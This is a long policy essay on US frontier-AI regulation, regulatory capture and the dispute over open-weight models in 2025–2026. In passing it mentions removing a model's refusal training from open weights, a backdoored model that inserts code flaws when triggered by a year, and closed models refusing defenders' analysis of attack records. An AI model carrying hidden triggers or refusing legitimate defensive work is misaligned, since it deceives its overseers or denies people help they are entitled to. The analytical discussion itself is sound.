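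Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, the strictest bill, though they should have supported it if strict rules mainly protected the largest companies. The bill's best-known supporter in the industry was Musk, whose AI company was then a newcomer trying to catch up. Anthropic gave it only weak support, writing that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen's firm said the bill would hurt start-ups, but it also owned shares in large AI companies, so its opposition doesn't show whether it was protecting the start-ups or the large companies.

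In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that an early version of the RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, answered that it didn't apply to small companies. Anthropic, which Sacks would soon accuse of trying to crush start-ups, was objecting on their behalf, although the change it wanted would also have reduced its own fines.

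The bills that became law were much weaker than SB 1047. California legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before it passed. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, along with protection for whistleblowers, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general move from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois were the three states with laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which considers compulsory transparency the right place to start.

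### Capture by weakening the rules

Economists usually worry that an industry will capture its regulator and use it to keep rivals out. An industry can also use its influence to get weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied both possibilities in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by interviewing 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

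Fifteen of the 17 said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, which means getting officials to discuss the problems and solutions the companies prefer. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said companies control what information officials see. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to this influence because the technology changes quickly and companies know far more about it than officials do, so officials turn for advice to the firms they are supposed to regulate.

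Seventeen interviews are evidence of what experts fear, but not of how often companies get the rules they want. The history of the bills is better evidence, and it mostly supports the experts. In California and New York, industry pressure visibly removed duties from the bills, and there is much less evidence that it added duties that would burden smaller rivals.

Weak rules can still help large firms. CSIS observes that the bills that became law mostly mirror what the leading companies already do. Anthropic, for example, has published a safety policy since 2023, so a law that requires one costs it very little, while a new company would have to write its own. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The advantage is real, but a safety plan is cheap for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a single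 $100 million training run, and companies at the frontier now spend many times $100 million.

### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. After Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was written to spare small firms. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. His point about customers is fair for start-ups that buy AI models, but it doesn't cover those that hope to build better ones.

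At that stage Sacks's charge was hard to sustain, because SB 53 mostly required companies to publish documents. The charge became more serious the next year, when Anthropic asked for much stronger rules. In June 2026 Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had changed his position. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and he feared that a detailed law would create a lot of pointless work while missing the real risks. This had already happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, and a law would be harder to correct, so he supported transparency first. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had arrived and that transparency was no longer enough.

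He now wants AI regulation to resemble how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or order its developer to withdraw it. To prevent abuse, he would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

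A regulator that can block models can keep new companies out of the market, so Stigler's warning applies to this proposal much more than to SB 53. Amodei's comparison also partly supports his critics. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, mainly because a new jet costs billions of dollars to develop, though certification adds to the cost. The FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Airline travel is still extremely safe, and few passengers would give up certification to have more manufacturers to choose from.

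The quarrel resumed in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this complete nonsense. Amodei replied on X that people don't have to choose between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. He said people in Silicon Valley tend to assume that regulation always leads to capture, and capture to concentrated power, but that the result depends on what the rule contains. He added that fair institutions can also spread power more widely, and compared them to courts, which may be stuffy but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does.

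*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed the post. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval that would disadvantage the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

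Kahn sides with Amodei and repeats Stuart Russell's line that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, which shows that regulation does not always destroy competition. But one cook can open a sandwich shop with a small loan, so the example is weak evidence about an industry that is already enormously expensive to enter.

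The length of the queue would depend mainly on how many models need approval and how many people test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposal by OpenAI, counts only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. It also warns that an approval requirement has little force unless the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. An underfunded agency could therefore either create the queue that Sacks fears or grant meaningless approvals.

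### Who the thresholds miss and who they catch

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. In the August post he said SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower limit. He also wants stricter tests for the best models than for weaker ones.

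This is broadly true. In the earlier example, a rule that starts at $500 million of revenue would cost the small company nothing. A company exactly at the threshold would pay $1 per customer, or 1 per cent of its revenue. The first three steps of the capture argument fail for every firm below the threshold, and the burden on firms just above it is probably too light to matter.

But Amodei overstated how complete the exemption is. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use the revenue test only to define a "large" frontier developer. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOPs therefore has some duties in California even if it has never sold anything. These include reporting serious incidents and publishing basic information about a new model. Neither should stop a company that can afford that much computing power.

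Anthropic's own proposal would cover more companies. Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside Amodei's essay that applies to developers of models above 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold in California. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test seems sensible for safety, since a laboratory with no customers can still build a dangerous model. It would also cover well-funded newcomers that have not yet found a way to make money, the kind of company that might overtake Anthropic.

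Lowering the compute threshold also makes a large difference. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOPs, all made by OpenAI and xAI, and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. The first number is surely too low, because most developers no longer disclose how much computing they use, and Anthropic, which has no model among the three, has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. On these figures, a threshold of 10^25 would cover roughly six times as many models, before the revenue and spending tests removed some of them.

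How much a threshold burdens a company also depends on what happens once the company crosses it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. An unusually large number of firms stopped growing at 49, and the researchers estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above the threshold. An AI start-up nearing a $500 million revenue threshold is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety plan, but it might think harder about growing if crossing the threshold meant waiting for permission to release its products.

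Waiting for approval costs a newcomer much more than paperwork does. Suppose a challenger spends $1 billion a year, has no other product, and waits 90 days for approval. It will spend about $250 million with no revenue, while an established company in the same queue can keep selling its previous model. Of the duties in these proposals, approval before release therefore fits Andreessen's theory best. A regulator could reduce this cost by promising a decision within a fixed number of days, or by testing models while developers are still working on them.

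Amodei makes a similar claim about pacing. He says Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models and leave those behind free to catch up, which would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers. If a rule limits how capable any model may be, a challenger can catch up, as he says, but it can't then win customers by being far better, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic won theirs. The leaders would keep their existing customers and their famous names. A limit on the speed of development would be better for challengers, since a company that started behind could still pass a leader that was moving slowly.

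Thresholds protect small companies, so Sacks was wrong to treat SB 53 as an attack on them. The thresholds give much less protection to the few companies that might soon compete with Anthropic at the frontier. It is hard to see how any safety rule could exempt those companies, because a new company's frontier model can be just as dangerous as an established company's.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

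In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft did not look like an attempt to shut out rivals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

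Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. A court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, without letting the Commerce Department write stronger standards later.

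The October draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework. In the framework, the company had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It had also suggested licensing and rating outside evaluators, and assigning them at random so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft's provision for court approval was not a complete reversal, because the June framework had listed it as one possible safeguard against government overreach.

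After days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. If so, Anthropic was weakening the rules it would have to obey, much as the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues would expect. A company that wanted the government to keep its rivals off the market would have been unlikely to make it so difficult for the government to block anyone's model.

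### The bills before Congress

In early December three bills on frontier AI were competing for support in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that matter for competition:

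- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months.
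- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, based developers' duties on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft from the same sponsors applied only to companies with more than $50 million of revenue, so it would have exempted a start-up with no sales. That draft would also have overridden many state laws. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), judged that it would do more harm than good for that reason, though he thought it was otherwise the best federal proposal so far.

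Overriding state laws would help companies of every size, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. If the federal rules were also weak, the largest companies would benefit most, since they are the ones the state laws bind. This may be why the industry has put so much effort into overriding those laws, including through the super PAC Leading the Future.

MONITOR carries the greatest risk of capture of the three, because it gives officials control over entry. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", which a follower of Stigler would take as a warning. SAFE uses government evaluators, who don't depend on the companies for fees, but its liability rule could be hard on challengers. A large company can pay for an expensive accident out of its profits,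 while a start-up might need insurance that nobody will sell it. Liability also rewards companies of any size for making their models safer, and does so more directly than a licence.

Groups other than large AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. These groups could press a central AI regulator to protect them from the technology. This would do more than a lack of start-ups to delay the benefits that techno-optimists hope for, since a regulator that began by testing for biological weapons could end up deciding whether software may give medical advice. Amodei's plan to limit the regulator's power to four named dangers is only a partial answer, because Congress could later add to the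 list.

Opponents of licensing also need to compare it with current practice. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed commitments on audits and internal controls. Duball describes these commitments as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments place no burden on smaller rivals while they remain voluntary, but they could become a barrier if the government later required every developer to meet standards that these six companies had written for themselves.

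Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, since officials already have a say in when advanced models are released. On that reading, frontier companies already need a kind of permission, but no statute sets a test or a deadline, or grants a right to appeal. Such a system favours companies whose chief executives can get a meeting at the White House. A published licensing test would still hinder newcomers, but they would know what they had to pass.

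## The case for open-weight models

A start-up that can download a strong model for free doesn't have to train its own. Many techno-optimists therefore see open-weight models as the best protection against a few companies controlling AI. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay for a16z that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

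### What release allows and what nobody can undo

Users can run an open-weight model, study it, train it further on their own data and pass it on. They usually can't see the data or code that produced it, so most "open" models are less open than open-source software.

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because copies can run on private computers that nobody monitors.

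Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open models on hacking tasks in 2026, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

The largest open models need expensive servers, so most people can't run them at home yet. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

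### Competition and price

Any company with enough servers can sell access to an open-weight model without having to recover the cost of training it. Competition between these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) examines prices and use on OpenRouter, a service where software developers buy access to many models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, about an eightfold difference. New open models scored about 90 per cent as well as closed ones on standard tests and usually caught up within 13 weeks, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for 80 per cent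 of the tokens and over 95 per cent of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. That is about 70 per cent of their estimate of the whole market's value. The figure probably overstates the waste. It relies on data from OpenRouter, which handles less than 1 per cent of the market, and it leaves out the cost of rebuilding software around a new model. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models.

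Standard tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models?* puts them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Customers who pay more for a closed model may therefore be getting an advantage that public scores don't show. In its most recent overall estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It compares this with the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

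Customers have since moved towards open models. Tunguz, an investor, reports in the blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. At that share, they would earn only about 27 per cent of the revenue if closed models still cost six times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than most, so the change in the wider market is probably smaller.

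Open models may be cheap to use, but someone has to pay to train them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to developers, who must therefore expect to gain from it later. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that some open developers may be relying on the spending of closed ones. They can do this by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If so, open models would lower the price of existing abilities while reducing the profits that pay for new ones, which should trouble anyone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

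### Inspection and security research

Outside researchers can test an open model without its developer's permission, and some safety research requires the weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike could run the model itself, so DeepSeek could not refuse the test or change the model while it was under way.

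After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse records of the attack, but commercial closed models refused because the material looked like hacking. The Next Web reports that staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to go through more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Open models can therefore be useful in an emergency, though companies with closed models could solve much of the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

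Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, in which outsiders find faults and developers repair them. But faults in a model are harder to find, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code line by line. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could write safe code until its prompt stated a certain year and then insert flaws, and that ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior. Repairs are also less useful against misuse, because a criminal, unlike a website owner updating a program, will keep the old version of a model.

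### Independence from companies and governments

A business that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data private, and no supplier can raise the price, change the model or discontinue it. The American export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. The Next Web reports that Zhipu's shares rose 33 per cent.

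Zhipu was advertising, but it had a point, because no government order can switch off a model that customers have already copied. This reassures a hospital that relies on the model, but it also alarms people trying to stop attackers from using it. A business with its own copy is still not fully independent, since it needs chips or a cloud company to run the model and depends on the original developer for the next version. It can keep using the old version, but AI improves so quickly that doing so soon becomes a disadvantage.

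### National influence

Open models can also spread the influence of the country that makes them. If programmers around the world build on Chinese models, Chinese companies gain a say in how the next generation of software works. Poorer countries are especially likely to choose a model that costs nothing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects China's open models to its industrial dominance.

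Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigated how far American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are already in wide use across the economy, and that American developers had no competitive alternative at the price customers wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their November report uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, as examples, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

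IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models.

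The committees' chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly fair, because Airbnb runs its copies of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The remaining dangers are dependence on future versions and hidden faults that ordinary tests may miss.

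OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. Supporters of open models see these figures as a reason for the United States to release better ones. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But open release is a questionable way to compete with China, since Chinese companies and the Chinese army can download the American models too.

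### The marginal-risk test

A criminal can already use search engines, hacking tools and closed models, so the danger of releasing a model is the amount it adds to what these make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea of marginal risk into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
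2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and ordinary tools.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to assess how much risk open models add. Based on the evidence available in 2024, it judged the added risk low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

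Applying the test to one release at a time can miss a growing risk. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the model before it. Every release looks harmless, but after 20 releases the chance of success is about 2.7 times as high. A fair comparison also needs a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any open model existed.

#### Cyberattacks

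Criminals or hostile states could use open models to break into more systems, more cheaply. Skilled hackers could already break into systems without these models, and attackers also buy stolen or illicitly resold access to closed models. Existing defences are fairly good, because organisations that install updates quickly can stop most attacks.

By 2026 there was direct evidence that open-weight models added risk. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A full attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for comparable closed models. In October Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received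 the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Open models were still well behind the best models on the hardest tasks. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control in 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in about 20. On the simulated network, which has no defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts.

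Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by several months, which gives defenders time to repair flaws found with the closed models, though this helps only those who make the repairs.

The marginal risk of open models in hacking is therefore no longer low, and the NCSC's finding that cheap open models contributed to the autumn's attacks agrees with the tests. Good security still stops nearly all such attacks, so the added risk seems worth accepting for the benefits. That judgement could change within months of an open model matching Mythos Preview.

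#### Biology

Another concern is that someone without training will use an open model to make a dangerous virus. Some of the necessary knowledge is already public, but laboratory skill is scarce, and companies that sell DNA can screen for suspicious orders. The evidence that open models add to this risk is much weaker than the evidence for hacking. In trials that compared AI with the internet, novices using AI gained knowledge but no clear laboratory skill, and the trials didn't isolate the effect of open models.

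OpenAI addressed open models more directly in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers made the model as dangerous as they could and found that it was still less capable in biology than OpenAI's closed o3. It was at most slightly better than existing open models, so OpenAI released it. This was a sensible use of the test, but it had the weakness just described, because OpenAI compared one release with the ones before it.

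The fifth step is the worrying one, because a software company can repair a flaw in days, but a new virus might spread for a year before there is a vaccine. Developers of closed models also tightened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, so releasing an open model with the same knowledge would now remove a protection that didn't exist when Kapoor and colleagues wrote.

The marginal-risk test gives different results for hacking and biology. The added risk from hacking is measurable, but people can mostly defend against it. No one has proven an added biological risk, but if it turned out to be real, nobody could recall the model and the defences would come too late. Even someone who would release nearly all of the strongest open models therefore has good reason to test them for biological danger first.

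#### Safeguards that survive modification

Open release would be much easier to defend if developers could build in protection that users can't remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues made progress on this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that the model never learned the subject. The protection held through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer.

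But the model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and it was far smaller than a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts. Results from Evo 2, a model that works with DNA, are less encouraging. Its developers left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data, but Black and colleagues reported in late 2025 that further training restored some of the missing ability. The approach also suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without information about software flaws would be bad at programming.

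### The dispute of July 2026

The argument about open models became a political fight after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July. K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the leading American models for many purposes.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation had blocked these plans, but some had since left. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told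 Axios that these laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months.

The administration narrowed its complaint to covert copying. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's systems.

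#### The letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. The first signatories also included Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

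They made all four arguments for open models and asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They admitted that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted the law to target unlawful copying through distillation without restricting distillation itself, which is a common technique.

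OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI had signed the letter by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google followed that weekend, but Anthropic never signed. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and DoorDash.

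#### Amodei's statement

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer, because it would not stop terrorists or foreign armies from using them.

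His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it released the weights. His other worry was misuse, where he thought open models could be more dangerous because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He proposed three measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and prevent smuggling
- punish industrial-scale distillation
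- require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as an example of a field where it helps attackers more.

#### Techdirt's criticism

Techdirt (2026), a technology blog that has long opposed restrictions on the internet, replied that Amodei rejected a ban on open models but asked the government to forbid the conditions that make good ones possible. It argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also raised the familiar worry that compulsory tests would protect the largest companies. It considered Anthropic a poor judge of copying because the company had trained its own models on pirated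 books.

The objection about distillation is weaker than it looks, because Amodei wanted to punish distillation mainly to slow China's government, and testing models for dangerous abilities wouldn't do that. Techdirt had better reason to doubt that K3 was a copy of Fable 5, which had been available for only about two or three weeks before K3 appeared. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because a developer could still have used Fable 5's answers late in training.

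Techdirt could have challenged the tests more strongly. Amodei would test open and closed models alike, but a tester has to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. Two models with identical abilities could then get different results because only the closed one has monitors. A strict limit would effectively ban the most capable open models. That might be right for a model that could help someone make a virus, but Amodei should then defend it as a restriction on openness.

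#### The outcome

In early August the White House agreed on a voluntary system for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. Supporters of open models had largely won. However, the administration left the treatment of Chinese models undecided, and the House committees reopened that question in November.

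### Positions and business models

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open models.

| Company | Main commercial interest | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model | Led it |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power and sells software; part-owner of OpenAI | Signed at once |
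| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in start-ups, many of which build on other companies' models | Signed at once |
| Meta | Sells advertising; now keeps its best model closed | Signed at once |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models; has released some open ones | Signed by the next day |
| Google | Sells closed models, computing power and advertising; also releases open models | Signed within days |
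| Amazon | Rents out computing power; Anthropic's largest investor | Signed by 3 August |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models; has released no open ones | Did not sign |

Nvidia has the clearest interest, and Huang had as strong a commercial reason to sign as Amodei had to refuse. Every business that runs its own model needs chips, and people use models more when they are cheap. Amodei's alternative would also have hurt Nvidia directly, because he wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

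OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, since cheap open models threaten their prices. But the letter didn't commit them to anything, both had already released smaller open models, and not signing was attracting bad publicity. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* points out that Amazon signed although it stood to lose if open models hurt Anthropic. But Amazon also rents out the servers on which customers run open models, so it profits either way.

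Meta's history shows how a company's position on open models can change with its interests. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models were the way forward and said Meta could afford to release them because it didn't make its money by selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. It scored 155 on Epoch's index, above every open model then available and a few points below the best closed ones.

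*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) states that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is hard to accept for Meta, which kept Muse Spark closed. Meta may have had sincere safety concerns, but it stopped releasing its best model at about the time it had one worth selling. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Companies tend to release their weights most freely while they are behind, so customers who count on free models from any one developer, Chinese or American, may lose them when that developer catches up.

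### Does fear of AI make it more secretive?

In September the libertarian magazine Reason published *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, in which Matthew Petti takes the case for openness further. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many people in AI companies and safety groups believe that superintelligence is coming soon and could destroy humanity.
2. They conclude that only a few trusted organisations should control the technology.
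3. The public then can't find out what AI can do, and lacks the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.
4. Trying to make AI safe in this way therefore makes it less safe.

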